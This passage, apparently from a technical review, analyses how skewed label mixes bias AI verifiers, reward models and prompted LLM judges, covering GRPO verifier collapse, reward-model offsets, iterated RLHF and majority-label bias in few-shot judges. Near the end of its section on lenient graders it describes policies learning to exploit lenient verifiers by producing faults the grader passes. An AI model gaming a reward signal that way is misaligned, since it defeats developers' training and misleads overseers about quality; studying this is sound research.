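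Let *p* be the probability that the verifier gives the right verdict on a given solution. Pan and colleagues show in an appendix that the strength of a GRPO update varies with the standard deviation of the rewards, √(*p*(1 − *p*)). In a large group, the average push that GRPO gives the log-odds of the right verdict is exactly √(*p*(1 − *p*)). Under log loss, the usual measure in supervised training, the push is 1 − *p*.

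| Probability of the right verdict | Push under log loss | Push under GRPO | Groups of five verdicts that all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 6% |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 59% |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 95% |

Log loss corrects a verifier most strongly when it is confidently wrong, while GRPO hardly corrects it in that case, so the two give different results when the training sample is skewed. A verifier that cannot tell solutions apart calls every one correct with the same probability, *p*. If 25% of the solutions in its training data are correct, log loss moves *p* to 25%, where the upward push from correct solutions balances the downward push from wrong ones. Under GRPO, correct and wrong solutions push equally hard at any given *p*, because √(*p*(1 − *p*)) has the same value for *p* and 1 − *p*. Since there are three times as many wrong solutions, *p* keeps falling toward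 zero. *Critique to Verify* leaves out the division by the standard deviation, which changes the strength of each push to *p*(1 − *p*), but *p* still falls toward zero.

The verifier then has trouble recovering. When all five verdicts on a correct solution are "incorrect", they earn the same correctness reward. That reward equals the group's average, so every verdict's advantage is zero and the verifier learns nothing from its five errors. GRPO can reinforce the right verdict only if the verifier gives it at least once. In *RL Tango* the format score can still differ within a group, but that teaches the verifier only about formatting. A small penalty for departing from the original model also pulls the verifier slightly back toward that model.

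The lack of a training signal when all verdicts in a group are wrong cannot explain every collapse, because the baseline that Pan and colleagues tested collapsed under PPO. PPO compares each reward with a learned prediction instead of a group average, so it can still produce a correction in that case.

The prior-odds correction from the previous section also does not apply to these verifiers, because it assumes training with log loss. When a right verdict scores 1 and a wrong verdict scores 0, a model does best by assigning all its probability to the likelier verdict, even if that verdict is only slightly likelier. The log-odds of a verifier trained this way therefore contain no well-defined surplus that a developer could remove.

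### What balancing changes

On an even mix, a constant verdict earns only 0.50, and the opposing pushes on a verifier that cannot tell solutions apart cancel at every probability. The verifier can earn more only by separating correct solutions from wrong ones. Pan and colleagues make a version of this argument for pairs in their appendix. If the verifier trains on equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions and judges both about equally well, the combined update raises the probability of "correct" for the good solution and lowers it for the bad one by the same amount. Any change that would make the verifier more lenient or stricter toward both solutions cancels out. They note that the update has the same form as in direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

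They also argue that balanced training corrects itself when the verifier is better at one of its two tasks. Suppose it accepts 90% of correct solutions but rejects only 50% of wrong ones. The updates have a strength of 0.3 for correct solutions and 0.5 for wrong ones, so training concentrates on the weaker skill. But this holds only if the weaker skill is not much worse than a coin toss. If the verifier rejected just 1% of wrong solutions, the updates for wrong solutions would have a strength of 0.1, and training would concentrate on the skill that was already good.

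*RL Tango* keeps the uneven data but gives the rarer outcome more weight. It scales each update in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of solutions with the same outcome, correct or wrong, using a running average over recent batches. If 90% of solutions are wrong, each correct one counts three times as much as each wrong one, which reduces the imbalance from 9:1 to 3:1. The weights even out as the policy improves and the mix becomes more balanced. A ratio of 3:1 is as lopsided as the data on which Mirror-Verifier collapsed, yet the verifier in *RL Tango* kept improving, so there is probably no fixed degree of skew at which verifiers collapse. The two projects differ in many other ways, including the penalty for departing from the original model, which *Critique to Verify* dropped.

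Weights can prevent a collapse but not reverse one, because a weight multiplies the advantage, and in a unanimous group the advantage is zero. For the same reason, switching to balanced data after a collapse may barely change the verifier. Restoring a checkpoint from before the collapse is likely to work better.

Other developers have balanced their data as a precaution. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SCI-Verifier*, trained a verifier for scientific answers, using equal numbers of positive and negative examples in the reinforcement learning stage. They reasoned that with uneven data, the model might rely on how common each label was instead of working through the answer. Their ablation experiments, which remove or replace one part of the method at a time, test the training stages, the data source and the use of written reasoning, but not the balance of labels. The verifier's good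 results therefore don't show whether balancing was necessary.

Even with balanced labels, a verifier can stop reasoning. Pan and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with its extended reasoning switched off. Within 100 steps, its average response shrank from over 500 tokens to almost none, little more than a statement that the answer was correct or wrong. It verified answers much less accurately than with reasoning switched on.

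An even mix of right and wrong examples doesn't guarantee an unbiased verifier either. With reasoning on, the same model learned to discard nearly 50% of wrong answers during training, up from about 22%, while it discarded a steady 5% or so of right ones. If "wrong" counts as the positive outcome, its discrimination d' rose from about 0.9 to 1.6, and its criterion c fell from about 1.2 to 0.8. The verifier got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and its bias toward accepting answers shrank somewhat but remained substantial. The choice of wrong examples may explain this. In training, they come from the least common answer to each problem, which is often easy to dismiss. The hard cases are wrong answers that most attempts agree on, and when the verifier misses one, the method labels it correct and trains on it.

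### From total collapse to borderline items

A verifier that rejects everything is easy to spot from its verdicts, but a shift that affects only borderline items is harder to see. The reports of collapse describe performance over all solutions, without separating the close calls. The collapse plausibly develops from a borderline shift, since items near even odds are the first to change sides and, under GRPO, also receive the strongest updates. If a developer stopped training early or only partly corrected the skew, the verifier might still handle clear cases normally but give most doubtful ones the majority label. No one in these projects tested for this.

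The reports are also a biased sample. Developers investigate failures that ruin a training run, but they are much less likely to notice or write about a verifier that has become slightly too harsh on good work because faults were rare in its training data. These projects show no drift toward the minority label, but that is only weak evidence against it.

Judges can favor certain scores even when nobody has trained them on skewed labels. *MADRAG* (Keramati, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that language models prompted to score text, without task-specific training, avoid the extremes and drift toward the middle of the scale, and so fail to separate excellent work from poor work. This tendency could still come from ratings in the models' general training text, though no developer chose that mix of ratings. If a fine-tuned judge overuses the middle score, it would be hard to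 tell how much of that tendency came from the new labels.

This complicates the Themis case less than it might seem to, because the middle of the scale was 3 and the judge overused 4, which was also the most common score in its training data. A general bias toward the middle would have produced too many 3s. The collapsed verifiers had only two possible verdicts, so their scale had no middle. Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the only one whose starting point was recorded, rejected few answers of either kind early in its training, which is evidence against a built-in tendency to reject.

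An essay grader can be well calibrated and still put too many essays in the middle band. In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) fine-tuned an open model on 480 essays with human scores and tested it on 12,100 others from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The official scores put 11.0% of the test essays in the low band, 54.3% in the medium band and 34.7% in the high band. If a grader takes these shares into account, the evidence in an essay has to favor "low" over "medium" by almost five to one before "low" becomes the more probable band. A well-calibrated grader that always picks the most probable band will therefore tend to put more than 54.3% of essays in the middle. This minimizes the total number of mistakes, but it misplaces more essays by weak and strong writers.

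The usual summary figures would not reveal such crowding into the medium band. The model in Gayed's study matched the official band for 77.79% of essays and came within one band for 99.98%. With three bands, every one-band error moves an essay into or out of the medium band, so a grader that overuses that band and one that underuses it could both produce these figures.

The study also found that, within each official band, the model gave higher scores to writers whose first language was European than to those whose first language was East Asian. Gayed says the composition of the training data does not account for this pattern. Part of the gap may reflect real differences in essay quality rather than a difference in standard, because each band covers a range of scores. The official scores put 61.2% of German speakers' essays in the high band but 17.1% of Japanese speakers', so the German speakers'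 medium essays may also have been closer to the top of their band.

A grader can rank answers well even when its scores are too high or too low overall. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained *probes*, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations and estimate the probability that its current answer is correct. Most answers from strong models were correct, so the training loss gave extra weight to the rarer outcome. On problems from AIME, a hard mathematics competition, a probe trained on logic puzzles ranked answers as well as one trained on AIME (0.81 against 0.80, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but its average calibration error was 0.31 instead of 0.10.

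A changed base rate would produce this pattern if fewer answers were right on AIME than on the logic puzzles. But the subject changed too, and the calibration error doesn't show whether the probe was too generous or too harsh. Probes trained on easier mathematics problems had calibration errors of 0.25 and 0.28 on AIME, and they also ranked the answers less well, at 0.69 and 0.76. A different mix of labels would not by itself explain the poorer ranking.

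None of these experiments changes only the mix of labels and then tests each version of the grader on the same borderline items. The Themis project comes closest, since its developers trained the judge before and after balancing the data and tested both versions on the same benchmark. Hu and colleagues had three people score each answer in the current version of that benchmark, so the answers the scorers disagreed on could serve as borderline items. Hu and colleagues could score these answers with a judge trained on all the records, one trained on balanced records, and one trained after randomly deleting as many records as balancing removed. If the label mix caused the excess fours, the judge trained on randomly thinned data should still give too many, and its scores should differ most from the balanced judge's on the disputed answers.

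## Reward models and the policies trained on them

The judges and verifiers in the previous section learned from individually labeled outputs, whereas most reward models learn from pairs of outputs. Skew can leave these pairwise models with little evidence about outputs unlike those that annotators compared, but it cannot make them more lenient by lowering a cut-off, as it does with pass/fail graders.

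### A loss that ignores constants

A pairwise reward model learns from a prompt x, a response y_w that an annotator preferred, and a response y_l that the annotator liked less. Training minimizes the average of the Bradley-Terry loss:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

The pairwise loss depends only on the difference between two responses' scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change it. Adding a different constant for each prompt doesn't change it either, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. A reward model could therefore score answers to one question five points higher than equally good answers to another and have the same loss.

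When a model is trained on single pass/fail labels, the training data determines its intercept. Under log loss, the derivative of the average loss with respect to the intercept is the model's average predicted probability minus the share of acceptable outputs in the data. Training adjusts the intercept until the two are equal, so the intercept reflects the base rate. Under the pairwise loss, the derivative with respect to a constant added to every score is zero whatever the share of good outputs. That share can't be inferred from the comparison labels either, because each pair has one winner and one loser whether both answers are excellent or terrible.

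The ambiguity remains when annotators rank more than two responses. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to whole rankings, and Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) note in *Calibrated Preference Learning* that it determines its weights only up to a common factor. Because the weights are exponentials of the scores, multiplying every weight by the same factor is equivalent to adding a constant to every score.

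Some newer reward models are again trained on single labels. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained one on 186,000 chatbot responses. A language model inferred a grade for each response from the user's reaction, from 1 (explicit rejection) to 4 (explicit satisfaction). The reward model estimates the probabilities that the grade exceeds 1, 2 and 3, and its score is 1 plus their sum. All three probabilities depend on how common each grade was in the training data. In a sample of the raw conversations, 17% of users' follow-up messages were negative, 1% were positive, and the rest gave no clear feedback. Peng and colleagues searched for implicit approval to find more positive examples, and dropped the responses that remained unclear. The level of the scores therefore reflects the users who reacted, who may be harder to please than users in general.

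### Fixed cut-offs on raw scores

The free constant does no harm as long as a reward model only ranks responses to the same prompt. It doesn't change which of eight responses scores highest, and policy-gradient training removes it by subtracting a baseline, such as the average reward for the prompt. The constant becomes a problem when a developer compares the score with a fixed number, for example to select training data or to decide when an assistant should decline to answer instead of showing a weak response.

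Suppose that a reward model's scores for a policy's outputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that a filter keeps every output scoring above 1, which is 16% of them. After retraining, the model scores every output 0.5 higher. It ranks the outputs as before and has the same loss on any set of comparisons, but the filter now keeps 31%. If it had scored every output 0.5 lower instead, the filter would have kept 7%. All three versions would get the same result on a benchmark that counts how often the model picks the better of two responses.

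Such a jump can happen without any change in the data. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi start every new reward model from the same checkpoint but with a randomly initialized output layer, and nothing in the loss returns the constant to its previous value. The spread of the scores can change as well. Spread affects the loss, because larger differences mean more confident predictions, but it doesn't affect the ranking. If a new version multiplies every score by 1.5, the filter in the example keeps 25%.

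Constant offsets also matter when developers combine reward models. Wolf and colleagues tested policies trained on the minimum of several models' scores, which is meant to guard against outputs that only one model overrates. If one model's scores are all much lower than the others', the minimum is always that model's score, and the other models have no effect unless developers first put the scores on a common scale.

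An obvious fix is to rescale each version's scores to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but the result depends on which outputs developers use to compute those statistics. If they use the current policy's outputs, the filter keeps 16% of them however much the policy improves, so an output that passed last month can fail this month because the others got better. On borderline items, this would look like drift toward the minority, although the rescaling causes all of it. Developers can avoid this by computing the mean and standard deviation on the same outputs every time.

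A constant offset that differs between prompts is harder to remove, because removing it requires reference responses for every prompt. Peng and colleagues used 948 held-out responses to test whether scores are comparable across prompts. They measured how often a response that had pleased its user outscored one that had displeased a different user. Their model did significantly better than several reward models trained on pairs. The test favors their model somewhat, because the labels came from the same collection of conversations as its training data and were produced by much the same procedure. Still, models trained on pairs would be expected to have scores that are less comparable across prompts, because their loss never compares responses to different prompts.

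### What a skewed set of comparisons leaves out

If 90% of a policy's outputs are acceptable and a developer pairs them at random, 81% of the pairs contain two acceptable outputs, 18% contain one of each kind, and 1% contain two faulty ones. If the outputs were evenly split, half of the pairs would contain one of each kind. At 99% acceptable, 2% do, and fewer still if the faults are concentrated on a few difficult prompts. This skew reduces the evidence about how far apart the scores of acceptable and faulty outputs should be, but it doesn't favor either kind.

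In an extreme case, annotators compare weak answers only with each other in one round and strong answers only with each other in the next. Adding a constant to every score in either group then leaves the loss unchanged, so a model could score every weak answer above every strong one without penalty. A real network is unlikely to go that far, because the features that separate better from worse within a group often do so between groups too. But the gap between the groups is then based only on those features, and no annotator has checked it.

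Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama's *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard procedure, in which both responses in a pair come from the same version of the policy. The comparisons cover the range of quality that this version produces, and reinforcement learning then moves the policy toward the top of that range or beyond it. Wolf and colleagues cite Bai and colleagues' 2022 finding that reward models are poorly calibrated at high scores, which Bai's team attributed to a lack of data in that range.

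Reward models can be much less accurate outside their training range. Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, trained a reward model on short fragments of argument and used it to score full student essays. Its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.52, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on essays. The length and type of text both changed, so a change in quality alone might reduce accuracy less.

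### Refitting the reward model as the policy improves

Ackermann and colleagues show why a reward model fitted to the starting policy's outputs becomes less accurate as the policy changes. Among the reward models a network can represent, the one with the lowest loss on the old policy's pairs is generally not the one with the lowest loss on the new policy's pairs. Unlimited data from the old policy would not help, because a network that cannot represent human preferences exactly will be most accurate on outputs like those it was trained on. This is covariate shift combined with misspecification, as in the earlier example of a grader with one cut-off for both essays and calculations.

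Their remedy reuses the old labels. It multiplies each old pair's loss by

[π_new(y_w) × π_new(y_l)] / [π_old(y_w) × π_old(y_l)]

where π is the probability that a policy gives a response. Pairs that the new policy would be likely to write count for more. The labels remain valid because an annotator's preference between two given texts does not depend on which policy wrote them.

A summarization experiment tested the method on a policy of 1 billion parameters, with a larger reward model in place of human judges. The larger model scored the policy's summary above a reference summary 62.9% of the time after ordinary reinforcement learning and 73.6% of the time with repeated refitting. In tests on chatbot prompts, the gains were only about three percentage points.

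The reweighting itself may account for only a small part of the gain. Training normally includes a penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point. Ackermann and colleagues also changed this penalty to keep the policy close to its previous stage instead. In a separate comparison with one run of each variant, ordinary training reached 59.6%, the new penalty with the original reward model reached 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. About two-thirds of the gain therefore came without any change to the reward model. To stop a few pairs from dominating, the method also raises the weights to the power 0.001, which reduces even a ratio of e^100 to about 1.1. The comparison did not include a reward model refitted with equal weights, so refitting alone could explain some of the remaining gain.

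Another approach, which takes more resources, is to collect new comparisons on the current policy's outputs. Wolf and colleagues did this for four rounds, testing reward models with 70 or 160 million parameters and using a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the annotator. Each round added preferences on 1,000 prompts. After one round, the policy's true score collapsed once the policy had moved far from its starting point. After four rounds, the score stayed positive, though most of the improvement came in the first three.

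Keeping all the old comparisons worked better than using only the latest ones or a fixed-size sample from every round, possibly because it provided more data. By the fourth round, the full set was four times as large as either alternative. The fixed-size sample covered just as many versions of the policy as the full set, but it did only slightly better than the latest data alone. Wolf and colleagues also compared the distribution of each reward model's scores with that of the annotator model, but they first rescaled both to mean 0 and variance 1, so the comparison could not detect whether a reward model had begun to score everything higher.

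Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that refitting can reinforce a reward model's errors. Training pushes the policy toward responses that the reward model overrates, and these responses then make up the next training set. Even if the refitted model scores them correctly, the policy has by then moved to other responses on which the model has little data. Gauthier and colleagues call this failure *alignment collapse*. They derive a term, missing from ordinary training, that measures how much training the reward model on a given response would change the rewards it later assigns. Adding a simplified form of this term lowers the reward for responses that the model overrates and raises it for those that it underrates.

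They demonstrated the collapse in a small simulation. The policy chose points in a ten-dimensional space, and the true quality of a point depended on its distance from an ideal one. The reward model was a network with two layers of 32 units. It trained on the 50 most recent points, and each of the 4,000 rounds added five new ones. The policy first approached the ideal point and then drifted away. Keeping the latest 500 points did not reliably prevent this. Keeping the full history, which grew to 20,000 points, let the policy come close to the ideal. A reward model with layers of 256 units largely avoided the collapse even with 50 points. The collapse seems to mainly affect small reward models trained only on recent outputs.

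Evidence from language models is thinner. In an experiment with a 1-billion-parameter policy, a judge preferred answers from the corrected version to those from ordinary training in 63.2% of comparisons, excluding ties. That version used the true preferences to select responses, which a developer would not have. A version that estimated them from successive reward models won 54.6% of comparisons, excluding ties on 374 of the 817 questions. The experiment compared the methods' results and did not establish that ordinary training had collapsed.

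Some developers refit the reward model without new human labels. In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025), Shi, Huang and colleagues pair the updated policy's response to each prompt with its predecessor's and label the newer one as better. They discard a pair if the current reward model scores the older response higher by a clear margin. These pairs connect the scores of successive policies, which comparisons within one version cannot do. But the labels assume that the newer response is better, and a reward model could fit them by learning to recognize the newer policy's style.

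Over the short run that Shi and colleagues tested, the reward model's average on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons, rose from 84.7 to 87.0. Nearly all of the gain was in reasoning, and the score for ordinary chat fell from 99.4 to 98.2. A mixture of old and new pairs worked best. The policy scored 6.3 and 3.5 points lower on two benchmarks with only old pairs, and the reward model got slightly worse with only new ones.

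A reward model trained on pass/fail labels also learns the new base rate each time it is retrained, so it tends to pass more borderline faults as the policy improves. Human labels limit this drift, because if the policy gets worse as a result, the next batch will contain more faults and make the reward model stricter again. There is no comparable limit when a grader supplies its own labels.

### What calibration studies measure

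For a pairwise reward model, calibration concerns the probability that people prefer one response to another. Peng and colleagues report an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 2.76% for their model and 8.81% for ArmoRM, an established reward model. These gaps remained after they used half of the comparisons to fit a curve that turns score differences into probabilities. When they kept only the comparisons in which the scores differed by at least 0.2, about half of the total, accuracy rose to 87%.

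Thies and colleagues examined models from the leaderboard of RewardBench 2, a newer benchmark in which a model picks the best of four responses. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate, but the correlation was imperfect. It was strongest for safety and for spotting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that a model's confidence is a poorer guide to correctness in the last two categories because a small slip can make an answer completely wrong.

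Both studies use only differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score would not affect their results. A new version of a reward model could do very well on these measures and still double the pass rate of a fixed filter. Pooling can also hide errors, as Thies and colleagues illustrate with weather forecasts. Suppose forecasts give a 30% chance of rain in two seasons, but it rains on 20% of those days in one season and 40% in the other. The forecasts look calibrated overall but are wrong in both seasons. Similarly, a reward model could be overconfident about strong responses and underconfident about weak ones, and a benchmark that mixes the two might not reveal it.

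Peng and colleagues also found that a few hundred labels could greatly change a reward model's standard for refusals. Users often complain when a chatbot rightly declines a dangerous request, so their reactions mark good refusals as bad. The researchers corrected about 572 such labels, or 0.3% of the data. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter version without the corrections:

| | With corrections | Without corrections |
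|---|---|---|
| Dangerous prompts on which the model preferred the refusal | 90.4% | 28.5% |
| Harmless prompts on which it preferred the helpful answer | 72.0% | 97.0% |

With dangerous prompts as the positive outcome, discrimination (d') fell from about 1.9 to 1.3, while the criterion (c) rose from about −0.4 to 1.2. The model became somewhat worse at telling when a refusal was right and far more reluctant to favor one. The 572 labels were wrong as well as unrepresentative, so this is not a pure case of skew. But it shows that a small set of one-sided labels can reverse a model's verdicts on one kind of output, even if the rest of the data is unchanged.

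### What a lenient grader costs the policy

Suppose a policy trains with GRPO on pass/fail verdicts, and a share p of its attempts at a problem are right. Let FP be the probability that the grader passes a wrong attempt and FN the probability that it fails a right one. A right attempt then earns 1 − FN on average, and a wrong attempt earns FP. The difference is

J = 1 − FP − FN

The average reward in the group is FP + pJ. After GRPO subtracts this average, right attempts have an average advantage of (1 − p)J and wrong ones have −pJ. With a perfect grader, these advantages would be 1 − p and −p, so the grader's errors multiply the useful signal by J.

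In the two-curve example with a d' of 2, the cut-off from balanced data gives a J of 1 − 0.159 − 0.159, or 0.68. The cut-off from data that is 90% acceptable gives a J of 1 − 0.539 − 0.018, or 0.44. The policy loses about a third of its signal even though the grader discriminates equally well in both cases.

GRPO usually divides by the standard deviation, which makes the loss depend on how hard the problem is. The table shows the average push toward correct attempts as a fraction of the push from a perfect grader, for groups of eight attempts with independent errors.

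| Share of attempts that are right | Grader from balanced data | Grader from 90% acceptable data |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| 50% | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| 10% | 0.60 | 0.36 |

The lenient grader does the most damage on hard problems, where most attempts are wrong and it passes more than half of the wrong ones. On easy problems, it often removes the training signal by passing every attempt in a group. When 90% of attempts are right, it passes all eight attempts in 60% of groups, but all eight are right in only 43%.

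The effect of the surplus also depends on the form of the reward. If the developers use the grader's log-odds as the reward, the surplus of 2.20 is the same for every attempt and cancels when GRPO subtracts the average. If they use its probabilities, the surplus distorts the gaps between attempts. For example, it raises a good answer from 0.98 to 0.998, a borderline one from 0.45 to 0.88 and a bad one from 0.02 to 0.16. The gap between good and borderline shrinks from 0.53 to 0.12, so improving a borderline answer adds little reward.

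A lower J slows learning but does not reverse it as long as J is positive, because right attempts still earn more on average than wrong ones. More training can make up for some of the lost signal. Peng and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Their reward models picked the worse response in more than a fifth of the normal-difficulty comparisons on the RM-Bench benchmark, yet a policy trained on one such model's choices improved from 58.1 to 62.6 on average across six benchmarks. Training with ArmoRM, which was wrong in 28.5% of the same comparisons, raised the average to 60.4. The error rate in training may have been lower, because the policy learned from the highest- and lowest-scoring of eight responses, which are probably easier to tell apart than the benchmark's pairs.

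J counts both kinds of error equally, so a strict grader that fails 53.9% of right attempts and passes 1.8% of wrong ones also has a J of 0.44. Yet *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, the 2026 study mentioned earlier, found that policies learned to exploit only the lenient verifiers. This can happen because a grader's errors are rarely random. Suppose the lenient grader passes every wrong attempt with one kind of fault and 8% of those with another. If the two kinds are equally common, FP is 54% and J is still 0.44. But the grader passes only 98.2% of right attempts, so attempts with the first fault get slightly more reward on average than right ones. As the policy learns to produce that fault, FP climbs toward 100% and J falls to just below zero. A J measured at the start of training would not reveal this, so developers need to measure it again on the policy's latest outputs, separately for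 each kind of fault.

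## Lopsided examples and earlier verdicts in the prompt

A skewed training set changes a grader by changing its weights. A prompted judge has fixed weights, but its verdict depends on everything in the prompt, including any graded examples, records of past decisions or earlier verdicts of its own. If most of these give the same verdict, the judge can pick up that imbalance within a single call.

### Prior odds without training

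When a judge answers "Yes" or "No", its log-odds of accepting are the difference between the two words' scores. Graded examples in the prompt can shift this difference by about the same amount for every item, much as the log prior odds do in a trained classifier.

Laplace's rule of succession shows how much a few examples should affect a reader who knows nothing about the base rate and treats the examples as a random sample. After k acceptances among n examples, the reader's prior odds of acceptance are (k + 1) to (n − k + 1). Three acceptances out of four give odds of 2 to 1, which would raise the probability of accepting "in late 1989" from 0.45 to 0.62, while one out of four would lower it from 0.45 to 0.29. A judge marking its fiftieth answer after 44 acceptances and 5 rejections would have odds of 7.5 to 1, which would raise the probability to 0.86.

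Developers usually pick the examples to illustrate a rule rather than sampling them at random, so their proportions are not evidence about the next answer, and a judge that adjusts to them is making a mistake. Earlier verdicts in a session are better evidence of the base rate, but they don't affect how exact a date has to be.

### Majority-label bias and two corrections

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, used the term *majority-label bias* for a model's tendency to repeat the most common label in its prompt. They gave a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 four short texts labeled Positive or Negative, then had it classify a balanced set of other texts. When one label was more common among the examples, the model predicted that label much more often. On factual questions, 50.2% of its answers repeated one of the four example answers, when only 24.7% should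 have.

The order of the examples also mattered. Three positive examples followed by one negative led to nearly 90% negative predictions, so the tendency to repeat labels near the end of the prompt (*recency bias*) can outweigh the majority label. Reordering the same examples could move accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%. GPT-3 was also more likely to predict label words common in its pretraining text, regardless of the examples.

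Zhao and colleagues found that these biases typically combine into a simple shift of the model's probabilities. With one prompt, GPT-3 was 94% accurate when the cut-off for labelling a text Positive was a probability of 0.68 instead of 0.5. The prompt and the model's own biases had added about 0.75 to the log-odds of Positive, but the model could still distinguish the two classes.

Their remedy, *contextual calibration*, measures the shift with an input that has no content, such as "N/A". After one negative and one positive example, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being Positive, so even a balanced prompt can bias the model towards one label. The method divides each label's probability by its probability for "N/A". This raises the cut-off for Positive from 0.5 to 0.618, so a text with a 0.55 probability of being Positive is classified as negative. In practice, the method averages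 over three content-free inputs. It raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points on the tasks tested.

An empty input is not always neutral. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) tested calibration with empty inputs on a task where a model decides whether a sentence answers a question. When "N/A" replaces both the question and the sentence, the two texts match, and the model leans toward saying that one answers the other. Using random words instead did not solve the problem. A judge that compares an answer with a reference also reads two texts, so it would probably be miscalibrated in the same way.

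*Batch calibration* instead averages the model's probability for each label over a batch of real, unlabeled items and corrects each item by that average. With two labels, this puts the cut-off at the batch's average probability. Zhou and colleagues tested it on Google's PaLM 2 models and found that it outperformed the earlier corrections on average across 13 classification tasks.

For a grader, this correction has the same drawback as rescaling a reward model's scores on the current policy's outputs, because the average reflects the quality of the batch as well as the bias of the prompt. Suppose a judge gives good answers a probability of 0.9 and bad ones 0.2. The cut-off will be 0.55 on a batch that is half good and 0.83 on one that is 90% good, so an answer at 0.75 will pass in the first batch and fail in the second. Here too, developers can avoid the apparent drift toward the minority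 by computing the average once, on a fixed set of items. Zhou and colleagues also describe a version with one adjustable parameter, which developers can fit to labeled examples.

### A judge shown mostly acceptances

Ahmad and colleagues found that a judge became more lenient when most of its examples had a Yes verdict. A video model with 7 billion parameters answered questions about short clips from two benchmarks, NExT-QA and MSVD-QA, and Llama-3.1-8B, a small text model, judged each answer against a reference. The judge was given four examples, of which one, two or three had a Yes verdict, and it graded the same 200 answers from each benchmark under all three mixes. Two people marked the same answers without seeing the judge's verdicts, and another language model settled their disagreements.

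| Examples marked Yes | Accepted on NExT-QA | Accepted on MSVD-QA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| 2 of 4 (two sets) | 55.5% and 55.0% | 61.5% and 66.0% |
| 3 of 4 | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| Human consensus | 56.5% | 63.5% |

With mostly-Yes examples, the judge's acceptance rate was 29.5 and 19.5 percentage points higher than people's. With the other sets, it stayed within 2.5 points of the human rate. On NExT-QA, the judge wrongly accepted 66 answers and wrongly rejected 7 after mostly-Yes examples. After mostly-No examples, it wrongly accepted 33 and wrongly rejected 30. A later section uses such counts to distinguish a judge whose cut-off has moved from one that has become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

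The rise after mostly-Yes examples is drift toward the majority, as the prior-odds account predicts, but that account also predicts a fall after mostly-No examples, which did not occur. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leaned toward acceptance, so the mostly-No examples had to cancel that lean before they could lower the acceptance rate. Their figures give this little support, since with balanced examples the judge accepted slightly fewer NExT-QA answers than people did. Alternatively, many answers may have scored just below the cut-off and few just above it, so that an upward shift would change many more verdicts than an equal downward shift. The gap between the judge's Yes and No scores could help decide between these explanations, but the experiment did not record it.

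The one-sided pattern is based on a single small judge and only one set of examples at each skewed level. The mostly-Yes set also had a different mix of question types, but Ahmad and colleagues doubt that this explains the jump, because the judge's acceptance rates for the different types were only about nine points apart. That gap is better evidence about the effect of the questions being judged than about the effect of the examples.

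They also cite a test with only one example. Sets whose example was marked Yes produced acceptance rates 5.1 and 7.4 points higher on the two benchmarks than sets whose example was marked No. But each group contained only two sets, and the acceptance rate on NExT-QA varied by 18 points across all five sets. On that benchmark, the set that later caused the jump produced a slightly lower acceptance rate with its single Yes (58.4%) than one of the No sets (58.7%). A cleaner test would keep the same examples and change only their marks.

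### Past cases: the verdict pulls and the facts push

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, ran such a test on refund and claim requests. Some systems retrieve similar past cases and place them in the prompt beside the written policy to keep decisions consistent. The main experiment used paraphrases of nine public policies and 65 borderline requests. The language model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had approved each of these requests in some of four tries and denied it in others. Each request appeared with three past cases, which were near-copies of it with a few details changed so that the policy called for approval in one set and denial in the other. The researchers varied the decisions recorded for the past cases separately from the facts of those cases.

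One customer wanted a refund for a game because an update had removed its advertised co-op mode. The customer had bought the game nine days earlier and played it for three hours. The policy guaranteed refunds only for under two hours of play and left other requests to discretion. DeepSeek approved the request in none of six tries when the prompt included three past cases marked DENY, and in all six when the same cases were marked APPROVE.

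Across all 65 requests, DeepSeek's approval rates were:

| Recorded decisions | Past cases that deserved approval | Past cases that deserved denial |
|---|---|---|
| All APPROVE | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None shown | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| All DENY | 5.6% | 28.7% |

Without past cases, the approval rate was 55.1%. Changing the recorded decisions from DENY to APPROVE raised approval by 41.7 points on average. The increase was 32.7 points in GPT-5.6 Luna. On policies written for the study, it ranged from 31 to 54 points in three models. Letting DeepSeek reason before answering reduced the effect from 55.1 to 37.5 points in a paired comparison.

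The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. When no decisions were recorded, approvable past cases led to 26.2 points fewer approvals than deniable ones. One explanation is that approvable cases make the model more sensitive to what the new request lacks, such as a playtime under two hours. Another is that they raise the standard for later cases, as in *threshold priming*, where good earlier items lower the scores of later ones. The estimated effect was about the same for requests that human annotators would approve (24.6 points) as for those they would deny (23.3 points), so it is not simply a correction toward the right answer, though the uncertainty about the difference was large.

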